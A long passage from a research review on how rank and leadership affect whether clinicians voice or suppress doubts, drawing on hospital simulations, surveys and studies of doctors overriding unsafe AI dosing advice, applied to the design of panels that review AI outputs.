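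In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. The groups were small, so the estimate is imprecise, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points.

Suppose that each reviewer notices half of an AI's errors, that any one objection blocks the output, and that encouragement changes reviewers' willingness to speak as much as it changed the students' behaviour. A panel of three would then catch 39% of errors under the discouraging senior and 79% under the encouraging one, compared with 50% for a lone reviewer. If the result carries over from students to professionals, a few sentences from the chair could determine whether a panel catches more or fewer errors than one person.

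The senior's words may explain the difference between this experiment and the two with anaesthesia trainees. Sydor and Friedman varied the general atmosphere, while the surgeon in this experiment directly invited or forbade questions. The students had also just learned the rule he broke, and they could stop the mistake simply by not cutting. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the invitation raised the figure, the ban lowered it, or both.

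Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, put anaesthetists in their first or second year of training through a scenario with an unexpectedly difficult airway and a scripted error. The trainees challenged the error effectively, and those with an extra year of experience did so faster and better. These results differ from the Canadian ones, which suggests that the rate of silence depends heavily on the scenario and the people, so no single percentage from these experiments will apply to a panel elsewhere.

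### Hints, plain statements and takeovers

Whether a junior counts as having spoken up also depends on the researchers' definition. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) tested 59 Canadian students training as respiratory therapists or advanced paramedics. An actor playing a doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the mannequin's oxygen level fell, and he dismissed questions, suggestions and offers of help. The researchers counted only a direct challenge, such as telling him to stop, as speaking up. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) made one, taking 77 seconds on average.

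The other 21 students also realised that the patient was in danger. On average they asked questions or made suggestions four times and read out the oxygen level five times. The students who did challenge the doctor averaged three of each, partly because their simulations ended sooner. If Violato and colleagues had counted any relevant remark as speaking up, nearly every student would have met the criterion.

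Some students went no further than saying "I think that's a little low". Others said they would have to stop the doctor for the patient's safety, and a few touched his arm, tried to remove his instrument or moved past him to give the patient air. These responses would have different effects on a panel that reviews AI outputs.

| Behaviour | Example from the experiments | Effect on an oversight panel |
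|---|---|---|
| Hinting | Repeating the drug's name as a question | No override, and colleagues may not realise that anyone objected |
| Stating the problem plainly | Citing the potassium level and proposing another drug | No override unless the panel changes its decision |
| Refusing to take part | Not cutting when told to | Blocks the output if every member must confirm it |
| Taking over | Moving past the doctor to give the patient air | An override, if the reviewer has the power to make the final decision |

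A plain statement is much more likely to succeed than a hint, but others still have to act on it. Where panel members record separate verdicts, a clear disagreement can also send the case to arbitration, which a hint in the margin of a form marked "agree" would not do.

Taking over, the top of the scale used in these experiments, is the only behaviour in the table that could amount to an override by itself, and on most panels a junior cannot do it. A student can reach past a doctor, but a junior loan officer cannot issue a loan if the software requires a manager's approval. Refusal may be a more realistic goal. The students in the surgical experiment had a form of veto because the surgeon needed their physical help, and a reviewer has one too if the rules require their confirmation.

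Real cases show why researchers should not treat plainly stating a concern as a success in itself. *Axing the totem pole*, an article from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes a junior doctor whose senior pressed him to inject the cancer drug vincristine into a patient's spine. He voiced his concerns but gave the injection, and the 18-year-old patient died. In another case, a doctor told a senior that a child with chickenpox might be developing a life-threatening complication. The senior had the child sent home, and the child died that night.

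The senior in Violato's experiment had a stock reply to objections, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". All 21 students who never challenged him directly heard this, and some backed away from the bed immediately afterwards. But another 28 students heard it and challenged him anyway. A few students replied that they were responsible for the patient too. The experiment cannot show how much the phrase discouraged students, because the actors used it inconsistently and students who hesitated had more time to hear it.

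In *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 nurses asking them to recall an order they had thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. This difference could also have arisen afterwards, since nurses who obeyed such an order have a motive to remember it as someone else's decision.

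### What the simulations leave open

Participants know they are in a simulation, even when they don't know its purpose. They may speak up more than usual because they expect something to go wrong and can't be identified and punished at work. They may speak up less because no real patient is at risk and they assume an odd order is part of the exercise. None of St.Pierre's participants said they would have behaved differently in real life, but they had just learned they had let a patient "die" and may not have been the best judges.

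Violato and colleagues checked more carefully than most researchers whether students suspected the study's purpose. They asked students beforehand whether they recognised the names of psychologists known for research on obedience, asked them afterwards what they thought the study was about, and excluded one who had guessed. Many of the others showed frustration during the scene and laughed with relief when it ended, so they seem to have taken it seriously. All the students had been trained in speaking up about two weeks earlier, yet 36% never challenged the doctor directly.

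Most of the participants were students or trainees. The effect of experience in two of the studies suggests that experienced nurses and middle-ranking doctors may find it easier to object. They may also have more to lose from a quarrel with someone they will work with for years.

Because the researchers scripted the senior's reactions, the experiments provide little evidence of how often real seniors act on a challenge. The seniors in St.Pierre's study gave way to every clear statement, while the doctor in Violato's ignored anything short of a direct challenge. Real seniors will sometimes respond to a raised eyebrow and sometimes dismiss a clear warning. Designers of a review panel need to know how often each happens.

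For overrides, the most serious limit is that the senior is always wrong when the junior has the chance to object. Objecting is therefore always correct, and the researchers never see what harm it does when a junior objects to a sound decision. Encouragement raised objections from 30% to 82% in the surgical experiment, but nobody knows whether the encouraged students would also have questioned a correct instruction more often. If they would, an encouraging chair would increase mistaken overrides along with correct ones. Researchers could test this by having the senior give a surprising but correct order to some participants and a dangerous one to others.

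A clear right answer also removes much of the self-doubt that reviewers feel in practice. The students had just learned to burn before cutting, and a falling oxygen level is hard to misinterpret. The trainee in the lung case, however, has two scans that may not be comparable. People may stay silent more often when the evidence is ambiguous, but some of that silence would be reasonable.

Yet people do not always act, even when a problem is clear. In *Get Over It*, a simulation at McGill University in Montreal, 28 surgery residents faced staged harassment, which takes no medical knowledge to recognise. They responded passively far more often than in any other way, and often delayed intervening or comforted the victim without confronting the harasser. They did so even though the scene was part of an examination and they knew examiners were watching.

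### When the senior has only accepted the AI's mistake

In nearly all of these experiments the senior makes the mistake, whereas on an oversight panel the AI makes it and the senior only agrees. *Facing hierarchy*, a 2022 study of eight residents in a simulated obstetric case, comes closest to the panel situation because the supervisor endorsed an erroneous decision. But it is a small qualitative study, so it cannot show whether residents find it easier to challenge a decision that a senior has endorsed than one she has made. Simulations that give doctors unsafe AI advice provide only part of the missing evidence.

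Challenging a senior colleague may be easier when the error can be attributed to an AI than when it is the colleague's own, as when an anaesthetist orders the wrong drug. The trainee in the lung case can tell the others that the AI never received the older scan, which explains the error without suggesting that the head of department is incompetent. The head of department can then change her mind with little embarrassment.

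On the other hand, the trainee has more reason to doubt himself. Some of St.Pierre's juniors assumed that the senior must know best, although only one senior disagreed with them and pharmacology supported their view. The trainee disagrees with both the AI and the head of department, and a reviewer may give way to the two together even if he would trust neither alone. If she merely copied the AI's decision, he may give her agreement too much weight.

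Responsibility is also easier to pass on in a panel reviewing AI decisions. The doctor in Violato's experiment claimed all of it, which at least gave the students something to dispute. When a panel accepts an AI output, the junior can leave responsibility with the senior, and the senior can leave it with the system or its supplier, without anyone saying so.

The AI's errors may also lack the urgency that pushed some of the students to act. Half of the students worked with an actor in the room playing the patient's distressed sister. Violato and colleagues had expected her to distract the students and make a challenge less likely. But among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of the 20 who worked with her challenged the doctor, compared with 6 of the 20 who did not. The researchers think her distress drew attention to the danger. A panel reviewing a lung scan or a loan application seldom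 has anyone in the room who is visibly upset about a wrong answer.

Finally, some reviewers may correct the AI without telling anyone. When St.Pierre's participants noticed a fault they could fix by hand, they fixed it silently in 65% of cases. A reviewer who spots a wrong entry in the AI's input could likewise correct it, run the system again and accept the new recommendation. The patient or applicant would get a better decision, but the rest of the panel wouldn't learn about the error, and the record would show only that the humans agreed with the AI.

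## Observations and surveys of speaking up in hospital teams

Researchers have used interviews, questionnaires and observation of teams without scripted errors to study how often hospital staff speak up in ordinary work and how real colleagues respond. Experiments in which a senior colleague follows a script cannot show either. None of the interview, questionnaire or observational studies involves AI, and most can show only correlations.

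### Heart surgery teams learning a new operation

In the late 1990s, teams at 16 hospitals learned a less invasive form of heart surgery. Surgeons had previously closed off the aorta, the body's main artery, with a clamp. The new method used a balloon threaded into the artery, and the surgeon could not see or feel the balloon directly. According to *Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001), the surgeon now depended on colleagues to read the monitors and speak up. The researchers did 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals on how well they had adopted the method, using clinical data from all 669 of these operations in the first six months.

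In *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, Edmondson (2003) found that adoption tended to go better in teams whose members could speak up more easily. She reports two correlations, 0.55 and 0.47, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match exactly. With only 16 teams, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.8. Edmondson treats her results as tests of plausibility for later research to follow up.

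People spoke up more easily under surgeons who explained why the new method mattered and played down their own power (a correlation of 0.70). At one hospital, a nurse dropped a freshly removed vein on the floor during an operation, and the surgeon said nothing and went to get another. Nearly everyone Edmondson's team met there told this story, so the whole department knew how calmly the surgeon had reacted. A review panel chair's reaction to a mistaken objection could become known in the same way.

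The best predictor of success, however, was how much the team communicated with other departments, such as cardiology and the wards (0.66). This communication also correlated with good leadership (0.77). Well-led teams may do many things well, including speaking up. Success could also make people more open, because speaking bluntly is less risky when a team's first operations have gone smoothly.

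### Rank and psychological safety in newborn intensive care

For *Making it safe* (2006), Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units (NICUs) in the United States and Canada. Staff rated their psychological safety on a seven-point scale, using statements such as "Members of this NICU are able to bring up problems and tough issues". Doctors felt safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists.

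The gap was modest. The correlation between being a doctor and feeling safe was 0.14, equivalent to a little over half a point on the scale. Rank therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation between individuals, and many nurses must have felt safer than many doctors. The gap between professions also varied by unit, from almost none to large.

Part of the explanation may be leader inclusiveness, the researchers' term for words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They asked only the nurses and therapists to rate the doctors in charge, because doctors might think themselves inclusive when nobody else did. Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in average psychological safety between units. The gap in psychological safety between doctors and everyone else was wider in units where leaders scored low.

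That 55% probably overstates what leaders can achieve. Nurses and therapists rated the leaders and also supplied more than 90% of the safety ratings, so a unit with happy staff would score well on both. The figure comes from 23 units, with only about four doctors surveyed in each, so the gap within any one unit is very uncertain.

Nembhard and Edmondson also found that staff in psychologically safer units were more engaged in projects to improve care. The survey did not measure how often staff told a senior doctor that she was wrong about a patient, which is harder than joining a project.

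### Speaking up and performance in anaesthesia

Some researchers have recorded what people actually say. In *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions*, Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues (2012) filmed 31 pairs as they anaesthetised a mannequin. Each pair had one nurse and one resident, neither of whom was an actor. The researchers introduced minor complications, such as a slow heartbeat. Observers measured the share of time each person spent questioning, correcting or clarifying what the pair was doing. Two senior anaesthetists who did not know the hypotheses then used a checklist to rate each pair's technical performance.

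Pairs performed better when the nurse spoke up more, and how much the nurse spoke up accounted for 18% of the variation in performance. How much the resident spoke up accounted for 19%, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The two figures are almost the same, so they don't show that speaking up matters more when nurses do it.

Medical Xpress' *Speaking up improves anaesthesiological treatment, study finds* (2012), a press release from ETH Zurich, presents the association between speaking up and better performance as causal. But a skilled nurse may speak up more because she notices more, and may also handle the equipment faster. Her pair would then do well even if the resident ignored everything she said. All the pairs faced similar complications, which rules out another explanation, that some had an easier patient.

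The recordings also showed how real colleagues reacted when someone spoke up. Residents tended to explain what they were doing, and sometimes gave new instructions. Speaking up was much more strongly linked to explanations than to new instructions. An explanation may settle an unfounded doubt, but it may also lead a colleague to drop a sound one. Only a change of course counts as uptake, and Kolbe and colleagues did not test whether the changes were right.

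### What leaders say to invite objections

Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018), in *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, distinguish two kinds of inclusive language that leaders use. Implicit language uses words such as "we" and "our", for example "We need to decide about this scan." Explicit language invites contributions or thanks people for them, for example "What have you seen that I haven't?"

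*I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* (Weiss, Morrison and Szyld, 2023) summarises that research as finding that nurses needed more affirmation than doctors did that colleagues appreciated their speaking up. This makes sense if doctors already assume that "we" includes them. It also fits the surgical experiment, in which an explicit invitation seemed to work better than a friendly manner had with anaesthesia trainees.

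*Leadership and member voice in action teams*, which covers 105 episodes of surgical teamwork, found that team members spoke up more when leaders directed or coached the team, but not when leaders were merely supportive. A panel chair who is strict about the order of business may still hear plenty of objections.

Lead surgeons at three Swiss hospitals tried a fixed routine during operations in which they described the current situation, the next steps and possible problems, then asked for input. Tschan and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, compared 165 operations before the change with 206 after it. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff all rated speaking up as easier afterwards, by 0.28 to 0.37 points on the rating scale. The routine both informed staff and invited them to speak, so either could have made the difference.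 The ratings reflect how staff felt and don't measure how often they objected.

### How listeners judge a nurse who speaks up

Whether people speak up again depends partly on what colleagues think of them for it. Weiss, Morrison and Szyld tested this with 101 doctors and nurses from the emergency department of a US hospital. Each read about a young man with multiple injuries and a low oxygen level, and a nurse who thought he needed a breathing tube before going for a scan. Participants were randomly assigned to read a version in which the nurse said so or one in which she kept it to herself.

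Participants rated how much the nurse's behaviour had helped the team make the right decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the researchers excluded eight people who had misread the story, the nurse who spoke averaged 5.60 and the silent one 4.72. The case had no obvious right answer, so it resembles the lung case more than most of the scripted experiments do. Participants gave the nurse credit for speaking even though they could not be sure she was right.

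That credit depended on how safe the listeners felt in their own department. Among the 64 doctors, those who felt safest rated the outspoken nurse about 2.5 points above the silent one, while those who felt least safe rated the two the same. The regression figures for the whole sample suggest that about 70% of this pattern comes from ratings of the silent nurse. People who felt safe marked her down for staying quiet and rated the outspoken nurse only slightly higher than other people did.

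So colleagues who felt unsafe did not punish the nurse for speaking up, but they saw no particular value in it, which could also be discouraging. Feeling safe was not randomly assigned, though, so doctors who feel safe may differ from the rest in other ways, such as confidence. Calling a remark helpful is also easier than acting on it, and participants were not asked whether they would have put the tube in.

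### What nurses and doctors report about themselves

Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, asked staff at six Swiss hospitals about the previous four weeks. Nurses reported both speaking up and staying silent more often than doctors did. They could do more of both because they also reported having more concerns, probably because they spend the most time with patients. Nurses would therefore look bolder than doctors in a simple count of objections and more timid in a count of silences.

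Average answers to four statements, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), show more clearly where the professions differ.

| Statement, paraphrased | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The culture here makes it easy to speak up | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| I find it difficult to bring up concerns | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| My supervisors react appropriately to my concerns | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| I get discouraged because nothing changes | 3.0 | 2.1 |

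The survey also covered psychologists. The differences between the three professions could plausibly be due to chance on the first two statements, but not on the last two. Nurses found speaking up almost as easy as doctors did but were less convinced that it achieved anything, which suggests that for many of them futility is a bigger problem than fear.

Rank mattered separately from profession. The researchers described a meeting at which staff discuss a patient who is getting worse. The respondent knows that the patient has been suicidal in the past and notices that nobody seems to have assessed the risk. The senior doctor present does not mention it. The respondent's position is close to the trainee's in the lung case.

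Managers rated their likelihood of speaking up at 6.3 on a seven-point scale, and staff without a management role rated theirs at 5.6. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for profession, which itself made no significant difference. Both groups considered the risk to the patient equally serious, so the gap was not due to lower-ranking staff caring less or missing the danger.

### Why self-reports can differ from behaviour

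An average of 5.6 still means that most lower-ranking staff expected to speak up, but juniors in St.Pierre's simulator said nothing about 72% of the problems they noticed. The people and situations were different, so comparing the two figures does not show how far staff overestimate their willingness to speak up. However, the nurses who answered the questionnaire about Hofling's experiment also expected more resistance than the nurses in the experiment showed.

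About 65% of the Swiss staff said they had had a specific safety concern in the previous four weeks, yet 72% said they had raised one. The gap was larger for potentially harmful errors, which 45% said they had observed and 61% said they had addressed. Some people may have passed on a colleague's concern or raised one from an earlier month. Others may have overstated how much they spoke up, since good professionals are expected to do so.

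Hospital staff and researchers may also disagree about what counts as speaking up. A nurse who asks "are we giving that now?" may remember raising a concern, while the doctor remembers a question about timing. Violato and colleagues would have scored the question as less than a challenge.

Surveys also miss deference, because people who have adopted a senior's view have no withheld concern to report. Rank may have its strongest effect in these cases. People who have given up on being heard may not reply at all, and only 23% of the staff invited to the Swiss survey took part.

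### When two nurses check the same dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The two nurses work like a small panel, and either can stop the dose.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

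Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of them, or 1%. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. The researchers call this a primed check. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Where the rules required a double check, doses that got one had 11% lower odds of an error than doses that didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checked doses were not clearly safer. In a review of the wider research, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) also found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

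Thirty-six independent checks are far too few to judge whether such checks are useful. But the findings do show that staff can follow a rule almost perfectly on paper without the independence that justifies it. The same could happen under the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, because no one could tell from two separate log entries whether the second reviewer had looked at the faces before hearing the first reviewer's opinion.

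Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the rules did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for doses that one nurse checked alone. This may be because a nurse who asks for a check has a specific worry and gets her colleague's full attention, or because careful nurses ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway.

### Doubts that nobody hears about

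Observers cannot easily distinguish a team member who is withholding a concern from one who has none. Withheld concerns sometimes come to light after a patient has been harmed. CRICO, a US malpractice insurer, reports that it is not uncommon for reviews of surgical claims to reveal a co-worker who had concerns at the time and did not speak up. But these reviews start from cases that went badly. They miss nurses who silently doubted decisions that turned out well, so they cannot show how often unspoken doubts are right. Co-workers who know the outcome may also remember a vague unease as a definite concern.

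An observer in a working team hears only the doubts that people both have and voice, so she can measure only the product of the model's d and v. A reviewer who notices half of all errors and voices 40% of her doubts will object to 20% of errors. A reviewer who notices only 22% of errors but voices 90% of his doubts will also object to about 20%. Encouragement to speak up could make a large difference to the first reviewer but almost none to the second, who already voices most of his doubts and needs training in spotting errors.

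St.Pierre and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they could ask about each one and separate whether people noticed it from whether they spoke up. Researchers can't do this on an ordinary ward, because nobody has a list of the errors to ask about.

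## Simulated intensive care with an AI in the room

Researchers in London planted errors in an AI's advice to see how doctors, working one at a time, would respond. A Swiss group recorded when members of four-person teams voiced doubts to each other, but did not plant any AI errors. Together, the two studies cover most of the steps between noticing a problem and overriding an AI, although neither tracks a doubt from start to finish.

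### Unsafe doses on a screen

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital signs monitor and a screen for the AI's advice. A researcher played the bedside nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's doses, and the doctor could revise their own. Finally, the doctor was asked whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

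The researchers had written every recommendation themselves, with no real AI involved. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctors believed the system had performed well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

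Festor's doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). St.Pierre's juniors did much worse, clearly objecting to only 11% of the problems they noticed, but they had to interrupt a senior colleague. Festor's doctors only had to answer a question that came up with every patient, and they could disagree with a screen without embarrassing anyone. The 83% is therefore closer to a rate of noticing problems than to a rate of speaking up about them.

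It may also be too high because, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, their cautious definition of "unsafe" covered only extreme doses. The 29% is harder to judge, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. The doctors' own first choices varied widely, so some of those who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another safe dose.

A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe, and a hospital would probably not buy a system that erred so often. If doctors rejected unsafe and sound advice at the same rates in the earlier example, where the AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, they would catch about 41 errors and reject about 275 sound recommendations. After months with an accurate system, they would probably reject less of both kinds of advice.

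### Asking for a senior opinion

Juniors, defined as doctors with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was much larger in requests for help, with juniors asking for a senior's opinion 70% of the time and seniors asking for a second opinion 28% of the time. Judging by the margins of error, these two rates cover all patients, not just those with unsafe recommendations.

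Many of these requests had nothing to do with the AI. Doctors wanted help with 40% of patients before they saw any advice. The figure rose to 57% after unsafe advice and was 36% after safe advice, so a request was only a weak sign that the advice was unsafe. About 44% of the requests that followed the AI's advice concerned an unsafe recommendation, compared with 33% of all recommendations. If the AI erred in 5% of cases, the same rates would mean that only about 8% of these requests concerned an error. A senior who gets many unnecessary calls may start approving them without looking closely.

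Festor and colleagues also report that 92% of unsafe recommendations were either stopped by doctors or referred to a senior. In their abstract, they describe all of these as rejected, which overstates the result. Doctors let 13 unsafe recommendations through and asked for a senior opinion in about seven of those cases. No senior took part in the simulation, so 92% is the rejection rate only if a senior would have come, recognised the danger and overruled the AI each time. They consider this the most likely outcome, but a senior who looks at the AI's screen before the patient may also be swayed by the AI.

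Doctors whose doses moved furthest towards an unsafe recommendation were more likely to ask for another opinion. For one patient, the unsafe vasopressor recommendation seemed to influence the group's doses, but the effect was no longer apparent when doctors who had asked for help were excluded. Asking a senior could therefore protect patients when the AI has swayed a junior, provided the senior forms her own view.

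### A nurse who argues with the doctor

The experiment also tested social pressure. In one of the two unsafe cases, after the doctor had decided whether to stop the recommendation, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. The arguments concerned the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position.

In 36 of the 38 cases (95%), the decision stayed the same. The other two doctors, both junior, had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation but accepted it after the nurse spoke. If doctors stopped the recommendation at the usual rate before the nurse spoke, about six of the 38 had wrongly accepted it, and none of them changed their minds.

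Two cases out of 38 are too few to estimate how often this happens (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 18%). They also don't show that juniors are easier to sway. The group had 17 juniors and 21 seniors, so two doctors picked at random would both be junior about 19% of the time. The study also had no comparison group in which the nurse kept quiet, and a doctor might waver simply because someone raises the question again.

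The nurse had a lower formal rank than the doctors, who could ignore the arguments without harming their careers. A consultant who argued for the AI's dose would have higher rank and presumed expertise, so 5% probably understates how often a senior could talk a junior out of a correct override. But formal rank isn't the only source of authority in intensive care, where an experienced nurse may know more about these drugs than a doctor who arrived two months ago. The doctors had also committed themselves before the nurse argued, whereas the trainee in the lung case hears the head of department's opinion before giving his own.

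The AI's advice seems to have influenced doctors more than the nurse did, since the doctors changed a dose in 46% of all cases after seeing it. However, adjusting a dose is a smaller step than reversing a decision, and some of the adjustments may have been improvements.

Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for half of the doctors, showed that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe. But they gave its explanations no more attention and did not go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong. A doctor deciding alone can reject a dose because it looks absurd, but a panel member who does the same has little evidence to show a colleague who disagrees.

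### Doubts voiced after a look at the ventilator

In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied conversation within teams. They randomly assigned 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin in one of three emergencies, such as septic shock. The AI was Autovent, a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All participants had worked with it for at least six months. It offered no diagnosis, and people consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data.

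An observer sorted 9,850 actions and remarks into five categories. Speaking up meant voicing doubt about what colleagues were saying or doing, or contradicting it. In Bienefeld and colleagues' example, someone rejects a suggested heart diagnosis, citing the ventilator's breathing curves and a right lung that doesn't sound clear.

The researchers split the teams into a better and a worse half by clinical performance. They then counted how often one behaviour came directly after another and compared this with the number expected by chance. A positive z-value means the sequence occurred more often than expected, and a negative one means it occurred less often. Values above 1.96 or below -1.96 are statistically significant.

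| Sequence | z in better-performing teams | z in worse-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague, then voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then suggesting a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting a colleague, then suggesting a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable voicing a doubt when it is based on information from a machine, because they fear personal blame less. If so, an AI could make it easier for junior staff to speak up. The researchers also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own.

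The data fit other explanations just as well. Someone who already doubts a colleague's diagnosis has good reason to check the ventilator before saying so, so the doubt may have led to the consultation. Skilled teams may also read the ventilator better and find more that contradicts the current plan. The negative values for colleagues may partly reflect how conversation works, since people usually follow a question with an answer or another question, not an objection.

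Better-performing teams differed from the others in when they voiced doubts, but not clearly in how often. They voiced 5.7 doubts per 20 minutes and the others voiced 4.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.358).

The z-value of 5.09 measures how surprising the pattern would be if only chance were at work, not how strong the pattern is, and a weak tendency can produce a large z-value when there are thousands of events. Bienefeld and colleagues do not report what share of consultations led to a doubt. Their analysis also pools events from 22 teams, so a few teams in which somebody kept checking the ventilator and objecting could account for much of the result. Under their coding rule, a remark counted as speaking up only if it came after someone had consulted the ventilator or a colleague, which builds in a link between the behaviours. But the same rule applied to the worse-performing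 teams, and they showed no such pattern.

Some of the printed p-values are wrong. For z = 0.87, the paper gives p = 0.273, but it should be 0.384. Most of the printed values match the height of the normal curve at z, but a p-value is the area in the curve's tails. For new diagnoses in the worse-performing teams, the paper gives p = 0.012, which would be significant, but the z of 1.55 corresponds to p = 0.12. The paper also treats z = −1.92 as significant, although it falls short of the researchers' own threshold. These errors don't affect the result for z = 5.09, because its p-value would be tiny by either calculation.

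The main limitation for a panel that reviews AI outputs is that these people used evidence from the ventilator to challenge each other, and nobody had to overrule the ventilator itself. Bienefeld and colleagues recorded everyone's profession but do not report whether it was nurses or junior doctors who spoke up after consulting it, so the study cannot show that an AI narrows the gap between ranks.

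### Student teams with a chatbot

A small randomised trial in Finland suggests that an AI can also reduce discussion. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) put eight existing teams of final-year medical students through 18 trauma scenarios. Four teams could consult ChatGPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model.

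The teams with the chatbot talked less. Students often turned to the laptop or read its answers in silence, and the observers noted that these teams frequently left decisions to the chatbot without much discussion or checking. On a five-point scale for teamwork, all four teams without the chatbot scored 5, and the four teams with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. With only eight teams, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the raters could see which teams had a laptop.

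In three of the 18 scenarios, all four chatbot teams gave a wrong answer. One of these was about when to open a patient's chest after inserting a drain, and all four teams without the chatbot got it right. The chatbot may have led separate teams into the same mistake, which would make extra reviewers less useful. The researchers cannot confirm this because they kept no record of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot teams did better on another question, about the anatomy of the lower leg. All the chatbot teams typed their questions in Finnish, which probably made the chatbot's answers worse.

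A student who silently reads the screen and accepts the answer may have suppressed a doubt, or may never have had one because the chatbot replaced the conversation in which it would have arisen. Gustafsson and colleagues did not count objections, so we can't tell from the trial which happened.

Other recent simulations have measured different things. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, had 12 diabetes specialists each lead a team through a child's metabolic emergency with a GPT-4 chatbot. The specialists found that they had to filter and check its long answers when they had the least time, which may also leave less time for listening to colleagues. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) examined how a robot that reminded medical teams to give drugs affected their workload.

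Better measures may be needed first. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) write that the standard rating scales for clinical teamwork were designed for people working with people and do not capture the quality of a team's decisions to override an AI.

### Support for the objector or for the majority

An AI can give a junior a reason to object, as the ventilator may have done in the Swiss teams, but it can also give everyone else a reason to dismiss the objection.

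The nurse Adam Hart says the second of these happened to him in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. According to Scientific American, an AI system flagged a newly arrived patient for possible sepsis, and the supervising charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids immediately. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused.

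Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* adds that a nearby physician then stepped in and the patient got a slow infusion instead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) also lists the case but cautions that it relies on Hart's reported description. If his account is accurate, he noticed the problem and stated it plainly, but nobody acted on it until a higher-ranking colleague who happened to be nearby intervened. The charge nurse could also cite the hospital's protocol, which required fluids after an alert, so Hart was challenging hospital rules as well as the AI.

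Hart's position was much like that of the trainee in the lung case. Both had seen evidence against the AI's output, and both faced a superior who sided with it. The Swiss clinicians' machine displayed measurements that anyone could point to, but they all still had to interpret them. A sepsis alert is closer to a conclusion, which a supervisor can cite without examining the patient. This difference may matter more than whether staff trust AI in general, but no simulation has compared the two kinds of output in the same team.

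An AI's verdict can still help junior staff when it agrees with them or gives them a reason to call someone senior. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency care nurses received an AI's sepsis alerts and decided which to take to a physician. They escalated about 55% of the alerts, and the patients concerned were more likely to get antibiotics in time. However, the nurses may have escalated the most obvious cases, which physicians would have treated quickly anyway.

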